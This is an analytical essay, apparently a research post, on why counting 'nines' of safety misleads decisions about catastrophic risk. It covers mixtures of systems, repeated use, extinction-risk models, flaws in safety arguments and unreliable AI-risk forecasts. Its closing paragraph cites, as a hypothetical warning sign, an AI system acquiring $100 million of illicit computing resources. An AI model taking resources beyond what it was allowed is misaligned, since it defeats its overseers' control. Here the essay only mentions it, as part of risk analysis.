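A hypothetical system D has a catastrophe probability of one in a billion if a coin lands heads and two in a thousand if it lands tails. These are 9 and 2.7 nines, which average 5.85. A stakeholder who averages nines as if they were utilities therefore treats D like a system with a known risk of 1.4 in a million, almost as safe as B. But D's overall catastrophe probability is the average of the two probabilities, about one in a thousand, so D is as dangerous as A and her figure is too low by a factor of about 700.

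The mistake comes from averaging logarithms, which gives the geometric mean of the two risks (the square root of their product), but the true overall risk is their ordinary average. The error grows as the gap between the risks widens. If the developer improves the safe side of the coin from nine nines to fifteen, D's average rises to 8.85 nines, close to C's score, though its real risk is still one in a thousand. A developer could therefore make up for a dangerous system's low score by making an already safe system even safer.

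It may seem that nobody would toss a coin over safety. But developers do deploy mixtures, and Choo and colleagues give the example of an operator who routes 90% of traffic to a high-performance but riskier model and 10% to a robust fallback. Mixtures matter, they argue, because there may be no single system that everyone accepts. In one of their examples, three stakeholders rate three systems from 0 to 1, and each has a minimum:

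| Stakeholder | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Minimum | Mixture of 25%, 60% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Each system alone falls below at least one stakeholder's minimum, but all three stakeholders accept the mixture. If the third stakeholder's ratings were actually on the log-risk scale, however, a mixture with her average rating of 0.32 could carry a risk she would never have accepted.

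The error is larger with A and C than it was with the two chatbots. To keep the overall risk within one in 2,000, the operator has to send just over half of the traffic to C. An authority that averages nines would accept just over 5%, which would make the true risk almost twice its limit.

Nines can be a genuine utility for someone like a manager whose bonus depends on the number of nines on a safety certificate. She may reasonably be indifferent between a guaranteed 5.85 nines and a coin toss between 9 and 2.7, because the outcome that matters to her is the certificate, but the people the system might kill have no reason to share her indifference.

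### Equal credit for unequal harm

Reducing a risk from one in a hundred to one in a thousand is worth one nine, and so is reducing it from one in a hundred million to one in a billion. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the first reduction prevents 72 million expected deaths and the second prevents 72.

Ritchie's paper contains a less extreme case. In 2000 the head of NASA, Daniel Goldin, said he wanted to lower the chance of a major space shuttle failure from one in 200 to one in 10,000, and eventually to one in a million. The first step adds 1.7 nines and the second adds another 2, so the second is the larger improvement when measured in nines. Over 10,000 launches, though, the first step would prevent 49 failures on average and the second about one.

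A reader raised this problem in the comments on Tao's post. Tao had said that survival rates of 98% and 99% differ by 0.3 nines, while 50% and 51% are "essentially the same rate". But he had also suggested multiplying the probability of death by a money value, which makes both differences worth the same. Tao replied that nines compare costs in relative terms. Going from 99% to 98% doubles the expected cost, while going from 51% to 50% raises it by only about 2%. He agreed that the additional mortality is the same in absolute terms. Relative comparison is fine for a unit of measurement, but it is a reason not to use nines as a utility, since a bargain weighs absolute losses against absolute benefits.

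The stakeholder with k = 0.05 would give up as much as 0.15 of the benefit to get from A to B, and the same again to get from B to C. On a linear scale, the first trade implies a stake of about 150 and the second about 150,000. Her answers make sense only if the catastrophe becomes a thousand times worse when it becomes less likely. Howes looks for a scale on which people should spend the same resources on every unit of reduction, and considers log-odds. He admits that he has no good case for minimising them, and wonders whether it would be better to keep probabilities and outcomes separate.

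Tao's suggestion about money does show how to use nines without this problem. If death is as bad as losing $1 million, or six orders of magnitude more than a dollar, then six nines of safety bring the expected cost down to one dollar. The same subtraction works for stakes:

log₁₀(L × r) = log₁₀ L − nines

For someone whose stake is a million times the benefit, C has an expected loss of 10⁶⁻⁹, or 0.001 of the benefit. The logarithms only make the multiplication easier, and she still has to convert the result back to the linear scale before comparing it with a benefit.

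Another reader, Dara, described a related mistake in safety engineering. In *failure modes and effects analysis*, engineers score the probability and severity of each failure from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. According to Dara, the original military standard defined the probability levels as definite ranges, which widen very roughly tenfold at a time, but many later manuals leave the ranges out. If each step on both scales is tenfold, the scores are logarithms and the engineers should add them. A rare disaster (1 for probability, 5 for severity) and a moderate failure (3 for each) both add up to 6 and have the same expected harm. Multiplying gives them scores of 5 and 9, which makes the disaster look like the smaller problem.

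### Splitting one hazard into ten

A safety report may list several hazards, with a number of nines for each. Suppose system B has one hazard with a probability of one in a million. An analyst then divides it into ten more specific hazards, each with a probability of one in ten million. Each has 7 nines, so if she adds them up, B goes from 6 nines to 70, even though the system hasn't changed. Averaging doesn't fix this, because B would still go from 6 to 7.

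Adding nines across hazards can even make a person who faces more danger appear safer. Howard's paper lists American accident deaths for 1966, when the annual risk per person was about 270 micromorts from motor vehicles and about 100 from falls, or 3.6 and 4.0 nines. Adding the nines would give someone who faces both risks a total of 7.6, which makes her seem ten thousand times safer than someone who faces only motor vehicles. Micromorts can be added, and her total is 370. Howard can therefore sum his hazards, and he finds that the young man in his example should pay roughly $1,400 a year to eliminate all accident risk. To report a total in nines, an analyst can add the probabilities and then take the logarithm.

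### The infinite value of zero risk

As r approaches zero, the number of nines grows without limit. Tao says that ideally we would have infinitely many nines, but that we should aim for as many as we can reasonably expect and not demand an infinite number. A stakeholder whose utility is measured in nines cannot follow this advice. If nobody deploys a system, the probability that it causes a catastrophe is exactly zero, so deploying nothing has infinite utility and beats A, B, C and any other system anyone could build.

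A gamble with a 1% chance of having no system and a 99% chance of a system that is certain to cause the catastrophe also has an infinite average number of nines, so it beats C. This violates the continuity condition, which requires that a small enough chance of the best outcome not compensate for an almost certain disaster.

Excluding zero does not help much, because the stakeholder still gives priority to reducing ever smaller risks. With k = 0.05, twenty further nines are worth as much as the whole attainable benefit, so she would give up a fully useful system with a risk of 10⁻⁹ for a useless one with a risk just below 10⁻²⁹. She could cap the scale by using −log₁₀(r + 10⁻¹²), which never exceeds 12. But this is almost linear in r well below 10⁻¹², so her choice of cap determines which risks she treats linearly. In Howard's paper, by contrast, there is a natural limit to how much someone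 should pay for safety. His young man would pay $656 a year to eliminate every risk from motor vehicles, and Howard says paying $1,000 would be unwise.

### One logarithm of the overall probability

In the best defence of the log-risk scale, the stakeholder calculates the overall probability of catastrophe by the ordinary rules, accounting for every coin toss, doubt and hazard, and then takes a single logarithm instead of averaging nines. She does not claim that the result is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. It describes a preference that violates the independence axiom, which she may accept because many people violate that axiom in Allais's choices.

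This version handles several of the cases correctly. System D has an overall risk of one in a thousand and gets 3 nines, like A. Splitting B's hazard into ten leaves it at 6 nines. She can defend giving equal credit for unequal reductions by saying that she cares about proportions. Having no system still has infinite value, unless she counts the catastrophe from all causes. If the catastrophe is human extinction, she could then get at most eight nines per year whatever anybody builds, using Adrian Kent's upper figure for asteroids of 10⁻⁸ per year. But the scale would then give little credit for reducing risks that are already far below the background risk. With a background risk of one in 10,000, moving from B to C is worth 0.004 nines instead of three, and she would have hardly any reason to insist on C.

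Mixtures also become a problem again, in the opposite direction. With k = 0.05, A and C both score 1.15, so she is indifferent between them. An even mixture of the two delivers 0.85 of the benefit with an overall risk of one in 2,000, so it scores only 1.015. If her minimum is 1.1, she accepts A, B and C but rejects an even mixture of A and C. Choo and colleagues' procedure for learning what a stakeholder accepts starts with a question about each system on its own. If she accepts them all, the procedure treats every mixture as acceptable to her. This is correct for anyone who maximises expected utility, because an average of acceptable utilities is acceptable, but it is wrong for her.

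Moreover, a single logarithm still rewards uncertainty about r when people expect to learn more. Suppose one development process always produces systems like A. Another is erratic, and half of its systems have a risk of one in a billion while the other half have a risk of two in a thousand. Before anyone inspects them, a system from either process has 3 nines. After an audit reveals which is which, the reliable process still averages 3, but the erratic one averages 5.85. If stakeholders reward developers for audited nines, the erratic process wins, even if the developers deploy every system regardless of the audit and so cause just as many catastrophes. (If the audit lets people reject the dangerous half, it has real value, but a linear scale counts that value too.)

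The stakeholder must now decide whether to take into account the scores she expects to give later. If she averages them, she rates erratic systems more highly because they are uncertain, and she should give up as much as 0.14 of the benefit for an audit that cannot change any decision. If she ignores them and judges every plan by its overall probability today, she will make plans that she later abandons. For example, suppose the developer of system D offers to add a safeguard if the audit is favourable, which would reduce the risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion but sacrifice 0.1 of the benefit. Today she turns this down, because her overall risk would stay at almost exactly one in a thousand. If the audit is favourable, the safeguard becomes worth three nines, or 0.15 of the benefit, and she asks for it after all.

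## Repeated use and continuing risk

A stakeholder who insists on system C may have a perfectly linear scale and simply expect people to use the system many times. If r is the probability of catastrophe *per use* and the uses are independent, all N uses go safely with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

| Number of uses (N) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
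| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63.2% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63.2% |

Moving from B to C removes less than a millionth of probability for a single use, but it removes 63 percentage points over a million uses. (The figure of 63.2% recurs because N × r is 1 in those cells, and the chance of avoiding a one-in-N event N times in a row is about 36.8% for any large N.)

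This resembles logarithmic concern only for some values of N. When N × r is small, the total risk is almost exactly N × r, so ten uses of B carry a risk of about one in 100,000, and moving to C lowers it by very little. Over a billion uses, moving from A to B achieves almost nothing, because both systems are almost certain to cause the catastrophe. Someone who counts nines per use values all these moves equally, whatever N is.

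Nines have a natural meaning when people use a system repeatedly, because each extra nine lets them use it ten times as often at the same overall risk. The value of an extra nine depends on whether anyone wants the extra uses.

Repetition multiplies benefits as well as risks. For a single use, C is better than B if the catastrophe is more than about 250,000 times as bad as losing the benefit of that use. Over a million uses, choosing C over B lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 percentage points and gives up a quarter of the total benefit, so C is better if the catastrophe is at least 0.4 times as bad as losing the total benefit, or 400,000 times as bad as losing the benefit of one use. This threshold is a little higher than for a single use because the formula counts only the first catastrophe. Comparing the risk of one use with the benefit of a million is a serious mistake, because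 it can understate the expected harm almost a millionfold.

Some catastrophes also end the benefits. If the first catastrophe stops all further use, B is used only about 632,000 times on average out of a possible million and delivers 0.60 of the attainable benefit, while C delivers almost 0.70. A stakeholder should then choose C even if she doesn't mind the catastrophe itself.

### When uses fail together

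Suppose B's risk comes entirely from a possible design flaw, which exists with probability one in a million and causes the catastrophe whenever someone uses the system. Each use then has a one-in-a-million risk. A million uses together also have a one-in-a-million risk, instead of the 63% they would have if they were independent, because either every use fails or none does. Without assuming independence, we can infer from a per-use risk of r only that the overall risk of N uses is between r and N × r.

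Uncertainty about r has a similar effect. Suppose system D's risk per use is one in a billion if the coin landed heads and two in a thousand if it landed tails, so its average risk per use matches A's. Over a million uses, A is almost certain to cause the catastrophe, but D has only about a 50% chance, because it is very probably safe if the coin landed heads. An analyst therefore has to calculate the overall risk for each possible r and then average the results.

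A chatbot's risk also varies from one query to the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own probability of producing a harmful output and combine these probabilities like those of separate hazards. They find that a few queries often account for much of the overall risk. If two queries in a million each have a 50% chance of causing harm and the others have none, the average is still one in a million, but the overall risk is 75%. A test on a thousand randomly chosen queries would miss both dangerous ones 99.8% of the time.

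That is a realistic problem, because developers usually test models on hundreds or thousands of queries and then deploy them to answer billions a day. Jones and colleagues try to estimate the risk in deployment by extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries in a test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten (one nine) of the true figure.

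### A constant risk every year

For risks that continue over time, years take the place of uses. *The time horizon and its role in multiple species conservation planning* (2008) gives the probability that a species in a stable environment survives for T years as e^(−T/M), where M is its mean time to extinction. For an annual risk r, M is about 1/r. The option that gives a single species the better chance of survival over one time horizon does so over every time horizon, but the size of its advantage changes. If B and C had annual risks of one in a million and one in a billion, C's survival probability would be higher by a millionth after one year and by 99 percentage points after seven million years. The difference would then shrink as C's risk accumulated.

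Suppose that r is the annual probability of human extinction and that people can cut it permanently from one in a million to one in a billion. Expected survival rises from a million years to a billion. If every year adds the same value, the expected value of the future rises a thousandfold.

Measuring safety by the expected number of years before a catastrophe gives even more weight to reducing already small risks than the log-risk scale does. Going from A to B adds about a million years and going from B to C adds about a billion, so the second three nines are worth about a thousand times as much as the first three. On a linear scale for a one-off catastrophe, the first three were worth about a thousand times as much as the second.

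The number of nines is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for someone who values a future by the base-10 logarithm of its length in years. If the annual risk is constant, her expected utility is the number of nines minus about 0.25. If a coin toss decides between two levels of risk, she can correctly average their nines. But she must consider extending human survival from ten years to a hundred as good as extending it from a hundred million years to a billion. She does not value a future by adding up the values of its separate years, and the logarithm comes from how she values outcomes.

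The thousandfold gain also holds only if nothing else threatens the future. Adrian Kent's upper figure for extinction by asteroid was 10⁻⁸ per year. If we add that to both levels of risk, the permanent cut multiplies expected survival time by about 92. If other dangers total 20% per century, the same cut extends expected survival time by about ten weeks.

### A cut that lasts for one period

Few safety measures last for ever. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad calculates the value of a temporary measure, using a model from the philosopher Toby Ord. In the model, each century of human existence has the same value v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing has any value after extinction. The measure reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f) × r, and leaves the risk in later centuries at r.

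The action raises the probability of surviving this century by f × r. If humanity survives, it gets v from this century, an expected (1 − r) × v from the next, (1 − r)² × v from the one after, and so on, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × (v/r) = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on the risk r, because a higher risk leaves more probability to remove but shortens the expected future in the same proportion. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, as is halving it from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating it is worth no more than one century.

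The value gained is linear in the amount of risk removed this century, with a slope of v/r. If successive cuts in the same century each remove 90% of the remaining risk, the first gains 0.9v, the second 0.09v, and the third 0.009v. Equal proportional cuts have equal value, as on the log-risk scale, only across worlds with different background risks, because people in a safer world have a longer future to lose.

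Howes noticed earlier that the value of halving a risk depends on what happens afterwards. He compared halving a 50% risk with halving a 1% risk in two cases, first when surviving a single event brings a fixed pay-off R, and then when the reduction applies permanently to an annual risk. The middle row below adds the case of a temporary reduction.

| What the halving changes | Gain from halving 50% | Gain from halving 1% |
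|---|---|---|
| The risk of a single event | 0.25 × R | 0.005 × R |
| The risk in one period only | half a period | half a period |
| The risk in every period | 2 periods | 100 periods |

In the first row, halving the larger risk is 50 times as valuable as halving the smaller one, and in the last row the reverse is true. Howes was unsure about his comparison because he had started with the probability that one event causes extinction but ended with the rate of extinction from all causes.

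Confusing a one-time risk with a continuing one can make an enormous change look tiny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, which makes about 10¹⁶ lives, and concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this reduction must apply to the cumulative risk over all ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century has to be below about two in a million. If it is now close to 20%, as many people worried about extinction believe, it has to be cut by five nines, a factor of about 100,000, in every century. Bostrom's arithmetic would be fine if humanity faced a single danger and was safe afterwards.

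### If the risk falls later

The value of reducing risk therefore depends heavily on whether the risk stays constant. *High risk, low reward* also models a *time of perils*, in which the risk is high now but falls to a low level if humanity survives. If the risk stays constant at 20% per century, an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth a tenth of a century. If the danger lasts for two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, the same action is worth 160 centuries. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, the action is again worth only about a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably not survive to reach the safe period.

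The length of a period matters too. If the risk is constant and every period is equally valuable, cutting the risk for one period gains at most the value of that period, so a one-year cut is worth at most a year. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán uses years instead of centuries and lets a cut last for any number of them. In one example, an action halves the extinction risk for five years. The annual risk starts at a level equivalent to 20% per century and falls to 0.01% after a hundred years. The action is worth 28.6 years, but it would be worth only about 2.5 if the risk never fell.

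Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. People who think it is high now usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. In an online discussion, however, Thorstad granted that on many assumptions even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would make reducing extinction risk astronomically valuable. Tarsney likewise finds in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that very small probabilities of astronomical pay-offs may account for much of the expected value of trying to influence the far future. If so, the case for caution rests on reasoning that critics call fanatical.

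*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the chance of a long future isn't tiny. The Stern Review on the economics of climate change assumed an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, which gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The reply argues that the 10,000-year figure is far too low. Some dangers, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, may be transitions that humanity has to survive only once, and others may turn out not to exist.

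The annual rate is also uncertain, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's is at least ten times too high. Suppose 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely. We should average humanity's chances of surviving 10,000 years under the two rates, which gives 18%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the rate is low. Averaging the rates first would give only 0.4%. The correction is the same as for system D, and it seems a stronger objection to a constant rate than any particular forecast of safety. Forecasts also vary widely with the assumed pattern of risk. Sepulveda-Jimenez compared three patterns and got median estimates from about 1% to about 49% for the chance that civilisation collapses unrecoverably within a thousand years.

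Thorstad's cancellation of r also holds only if every century is equally valuable. If a century's value grows in proportion to its distance in the future, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half of the present century's value when risk is constant at 20% per century, and 50 times its value when risk is constant at 0.2%. Value could grow much faster than that. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) gives 10⁵² as an example of how many people the future could contain. If even a small fraction of them could live within the next few centuries, surviving this century would be worth far more than v/r.

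### Naming the exposure

A developer can report more nines of safety by measuring risk over a smaller unit. If a conversation has a thousand words and each word carries the same risk, B's risk of one in a million per conversation is about one in a billion per word, so B appears to gain three nines. The same change of unit adds three nines to every system, so the differences between systems in nines stay the same. This makes nines convenient for comparing designs before anyone knows how much people will use them, but you can't tell from those differences whether people will use the systems enough for the extra safety to matter.

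Before anyone applies either scale, a safety specification should define the total exposure that a decision authorises, which is all uses of all copies of the system until the next review. Engineers can still work with rates per unit, as aviation does with flight hours, if they also state how many units there will be and whether failures are likely to share a cause. The benefits and the stake L have to cover the same exposure as r. If the catastrophe would end the future, the specification also has to include the period that r covers and how long any reduction in risk will last. Risk also accumulates across reviews, so a thousand successive approvals, each with a risk of one in a million, carry a total risk of about one in a thousand.

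Suppose the parties agree on a limit of one in a million for the risk of a whole deployment, and they expect a million conversations before the next review. If failures are independent, each conversation may carry a risk of at most about one in a trillion. B's usual figure, taken as a risk per conversation, is one in a million, which is six nines short of that limit. C's is one in a billion, which is three nines short.

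## How far very small probabilities can be trusted

A limit of one in a trillion per conversation is useful only if somebody can tell whether a system meets it. Proofs and calculations can easily produce a number that small, but the people who write them make mistakes far more often than once in a trillion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how the chance of such a mistake changes the estimated probability.

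When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, they point out, the answer holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall risk also has to cover the case in which the argument is flawed:

total risk = (risk if sound × probability sound) + (risk if flawed × probability flawed)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but we think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible would leave a risk of one in a million on these assumptions, because it would eliminate only the risk that remains if the argument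 is sound.

Doubts about an argument can lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but they tend to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any figure we might fall back on is higher.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues look for flaws in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a flawed theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

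The paper uses rough proxies for the frequency of such errors. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about six papers in 100,000, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1–2% of drug administrations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. These figures don't apply directly to safety proofs, since a rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion and a safety team has more time than hospital staff. However, many seriously flawed papers are never retracted, so the retraction rate understates how often serious errors occur.

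Having a computer check every step of a proof should remove most errors of calculation, but the computer cannot check whether the world model leaves out something like lithium-7.

Developers may find it hard to get the chance of a flaw in a safety argument down to even one in a thousand. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The case argued that an AI model could not meaningfully help cyberattackers, and the part they examined had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, which they expect to be very difficult when the components involve judgements about the future. For the chance of a flaw to be as low as one in 10,000, each component could have at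 most about a one in 70,000 chance of being wrong. Several independent arguments for the same claim could make this easier.

### The collider arguments

The bound that Kent converted into 120 expected deaths came from an argument with about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far above the risk it was supposed to bound.

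The collider's safety case turned out to have a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence that natural collisions are harmless, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and obtained a bound of one in a trillion per year, about 2,000 times lower than the earlier figure of two in a billion. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the second group of physicists also changed one of its bounds, from one in 5,000 to one in 50,000, after Kent pointed out problems with its analysis.

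Some people worried that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the grounds for reassurance kept changing. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might. A 2003 CERN report said that any black holes would evaporate, but a year later a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned this. CERN then commissioned a new analysis, published in 2008. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who had worked on a safety report, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion" because the same evidence from cosmic rays counted against every new speculation. Johnson takes the remark as a sign that the reviewers were not detached, but someone would also say this if the cosmic-ray evidence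 really were that strong.

Ord and colleagues praise the 2008 analysis for using three arguments in sequence. The first is that black holes would evaporate. The second is that if they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would then already have done their damage. The third is that if both arguments fail, the survival of certain dense stars rules out black holes that grow quickly. Ord and colleagues still don't think the analysis shows the risk is acceptably low. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the total risk to 6.5 billion people must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only one in 10,000, the risk given a flaw must then be below 0.15%, and they see no argument for a figure that low.

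The result depends mostly on this last number, which is also the hardest to estimate. A physicist could reply that 0.15% is too high, because several speculative things would have to be true at once for the Earth to be in danger. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous.

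They also apply their method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and that we should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk rises to about one in ten million.

### What a flaw does to B and C

Suppose a developer has proofs of the figures for systems B and C. Each proof has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe probability is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in ten million to each system's risk.

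| | System B | System C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk as proved (chances in a million) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Risk including flaws (chances in a million) | 1.100 | 0.101 | 0.999 |
| Nines as proved | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Nines including flaws | 5.96 | 7.00 | 1.04 |

The absolute difference between the systems hardly changes, but two of C's three extra nines disappear. The flaw adds the same amount to both risks, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. But even a small addition to both can greatly change their ratio, which determines the difference in nines.

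A stakeholder with a linear scale can therefore choose between B and C almost as before. The stake at which C becomes better rises from about 250,250 to 250,275. Someone who values each nine equally must now value it at 0.24 or more of the attainable benefit to choose C, up from 0.083.

Allowing for flaws can still change a decision made on the linear scale. With a stake of ten million, C as proved is worth 0.69 of the attainable benefit, but after allowing for flaws it is worth −0.31, so it is better to have no system. The comparison between B and C is also reliable only because both have the same error. If C's proof is more complicated and has a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, C's total risk is almost as high as B's, and C is the better choice only for a stake above about 2.5 million. With a slightly higher chance of a flaw, C would be more dangerous than B.

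### A log scale with a limit

A stakeholder who still wants to count nines can allow for flaws by using

−log₁₀(r + e)

where e is the *residual error*, the probability of a flaw multiplied by the risk if there is one. In the example, e is 10⁻⁷. An arbitrary cap on the log-risk scale has the same form, but here the cap comes from an estimate of how reliable the argument is.

| Proved risk (r) | Nines as proved | Score when e = 10⁻⁷ |
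|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 3.000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 5.959 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 7 | 6.699 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 8 | 6.959 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 6.996 |
| 10⁻¹² | 12 | 7.000 |

When r is well above e, the score is almost the ordinary number of nines. When r is well below e, the score is close to

7 − 0.43 × r/e

which is a straight line in r. Each further nine is then worth about a tenth as much as the one before, as on the linear scale.

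The formula also shows that further work on C would help more by reducing e than by reducing the proved risk. Reducing the proved risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion adds 0.004 to C's score, while halving e adds 0.3. Halving e also removes about 50 times as much risk on a linear scale. The developer should therefore spend the next year checking the argument.

A second, independent proof would be a good use of that year. If each proof has a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in 100 million. This lowers e to 10⁻¹¹ and restores C's lead of three nines. But two proofs that use the same world model are not independent. If there is a one-in-100,000 chance that the model is badly wrong, e cannot fall below 10⁻⁸, and C's lead is at most about two nines. Ord and colleagues also recommend pitting a "red" team, which argues that the danger is real, against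 a "blue" team, which tries to assess it objectively.

As with ordinary nines, it is a mistake to average these scores over a mixture of systems. Having no system also still gets an infinite score, because there is no safety proof that could be wrong.

### Probabilities without precedents

Estimating e requires a number for how dangerous the world would be if our best argument failed, and some critics doubt that anyone can supply one. Some small probabilities can be known, and Ord and colleagues note that nobody could run a lottery otherwise. When a harm is acceptable to risk in testing, about three million independent uses without an incident would give 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million per use. It is much harder to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened and that nobody can safely test for.

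Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have no adequate basis. There is no class of similar events to count, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. There is also no theory of technological progress and governance comparable to the physics that lets astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. That leaves forecasters' personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among *superforecasters*, people with strong records of predicting other events.

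We cannot decide whom to believe about very small risks by looking for a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports less than 1%. We would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better. Overestimates of rare risks are practically undetectable, but under the first rule a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty if it happens. An uncertain forecaster therefore has a reason to report a number that is too high.

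The tournament's later results mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about track records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, accuracy on the first 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. But the same results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that the superforecasters' estimates should be preferred if any are used at all. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of incentivised debate barely changed either side's views.

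The wording of a question can affect estimates more than expertise does. The organisers also surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When the organisers gave them examples of rare events, such as dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was one in 30 million. That is 600,000 times lower, a difference of nearly six nines. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in an 80,000 Hours interview (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

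Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it can make sense to give a unique event a probability. They object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of numbers nobody can justify, and they prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay replied that if the estimates are so unreliable, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk, or why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Defenders of forecasting add that calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, and is vaguer than a number.

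### When the evidence fits both theories

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) raises a more radical objection, which applies even to a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. It calls a probability *canonical* if the evidence pushes every reasonable scientific framework towards about the same number. The risk of an asteroid impact is canonical because new observations of the asteroid's orbit correct everyone's estimate. But suppose that one theory of AI predicts disaster and another predicts safety, and both predict everything that has happened so far equally well. Another year without a disaster then gives no reason to favour either theory, so people who started with very different estimates don't move closer to agreement.

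Preferring the simpler theory does not settle the matter. In the formal version of this idea, each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial probability. But the length of a theory depends on the language used to state it, and a difference of 20 bits changes its initial odds by a factor of about a million, or six nines. New evidence can also widen the gap. If an AI model discovers many security holes, one person may conclude that its abilities are growing faster than people can control them, and another that the warning will lead governments to act.

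A critic of the essay replied that a civilisation that had never seen a meteor strike could still work out what a moon-sized one would do, and that everyday facts about algorithms, economics and politics bear on AI risk in the same way. The essay's author answered that people agree about how meteors cause damage but not about how AI would. This seems a fair description of the present disagreement, but it does not show that the disagreement must last. The argument assumes that the rival theories fit the evidence equally well, and theories about how AI systems behave can predict different experimental results. The essay's own remedy relies on such differences, since it recommends that opponents agree in advance on a warning sign, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources, and on which way it should move their estimates.

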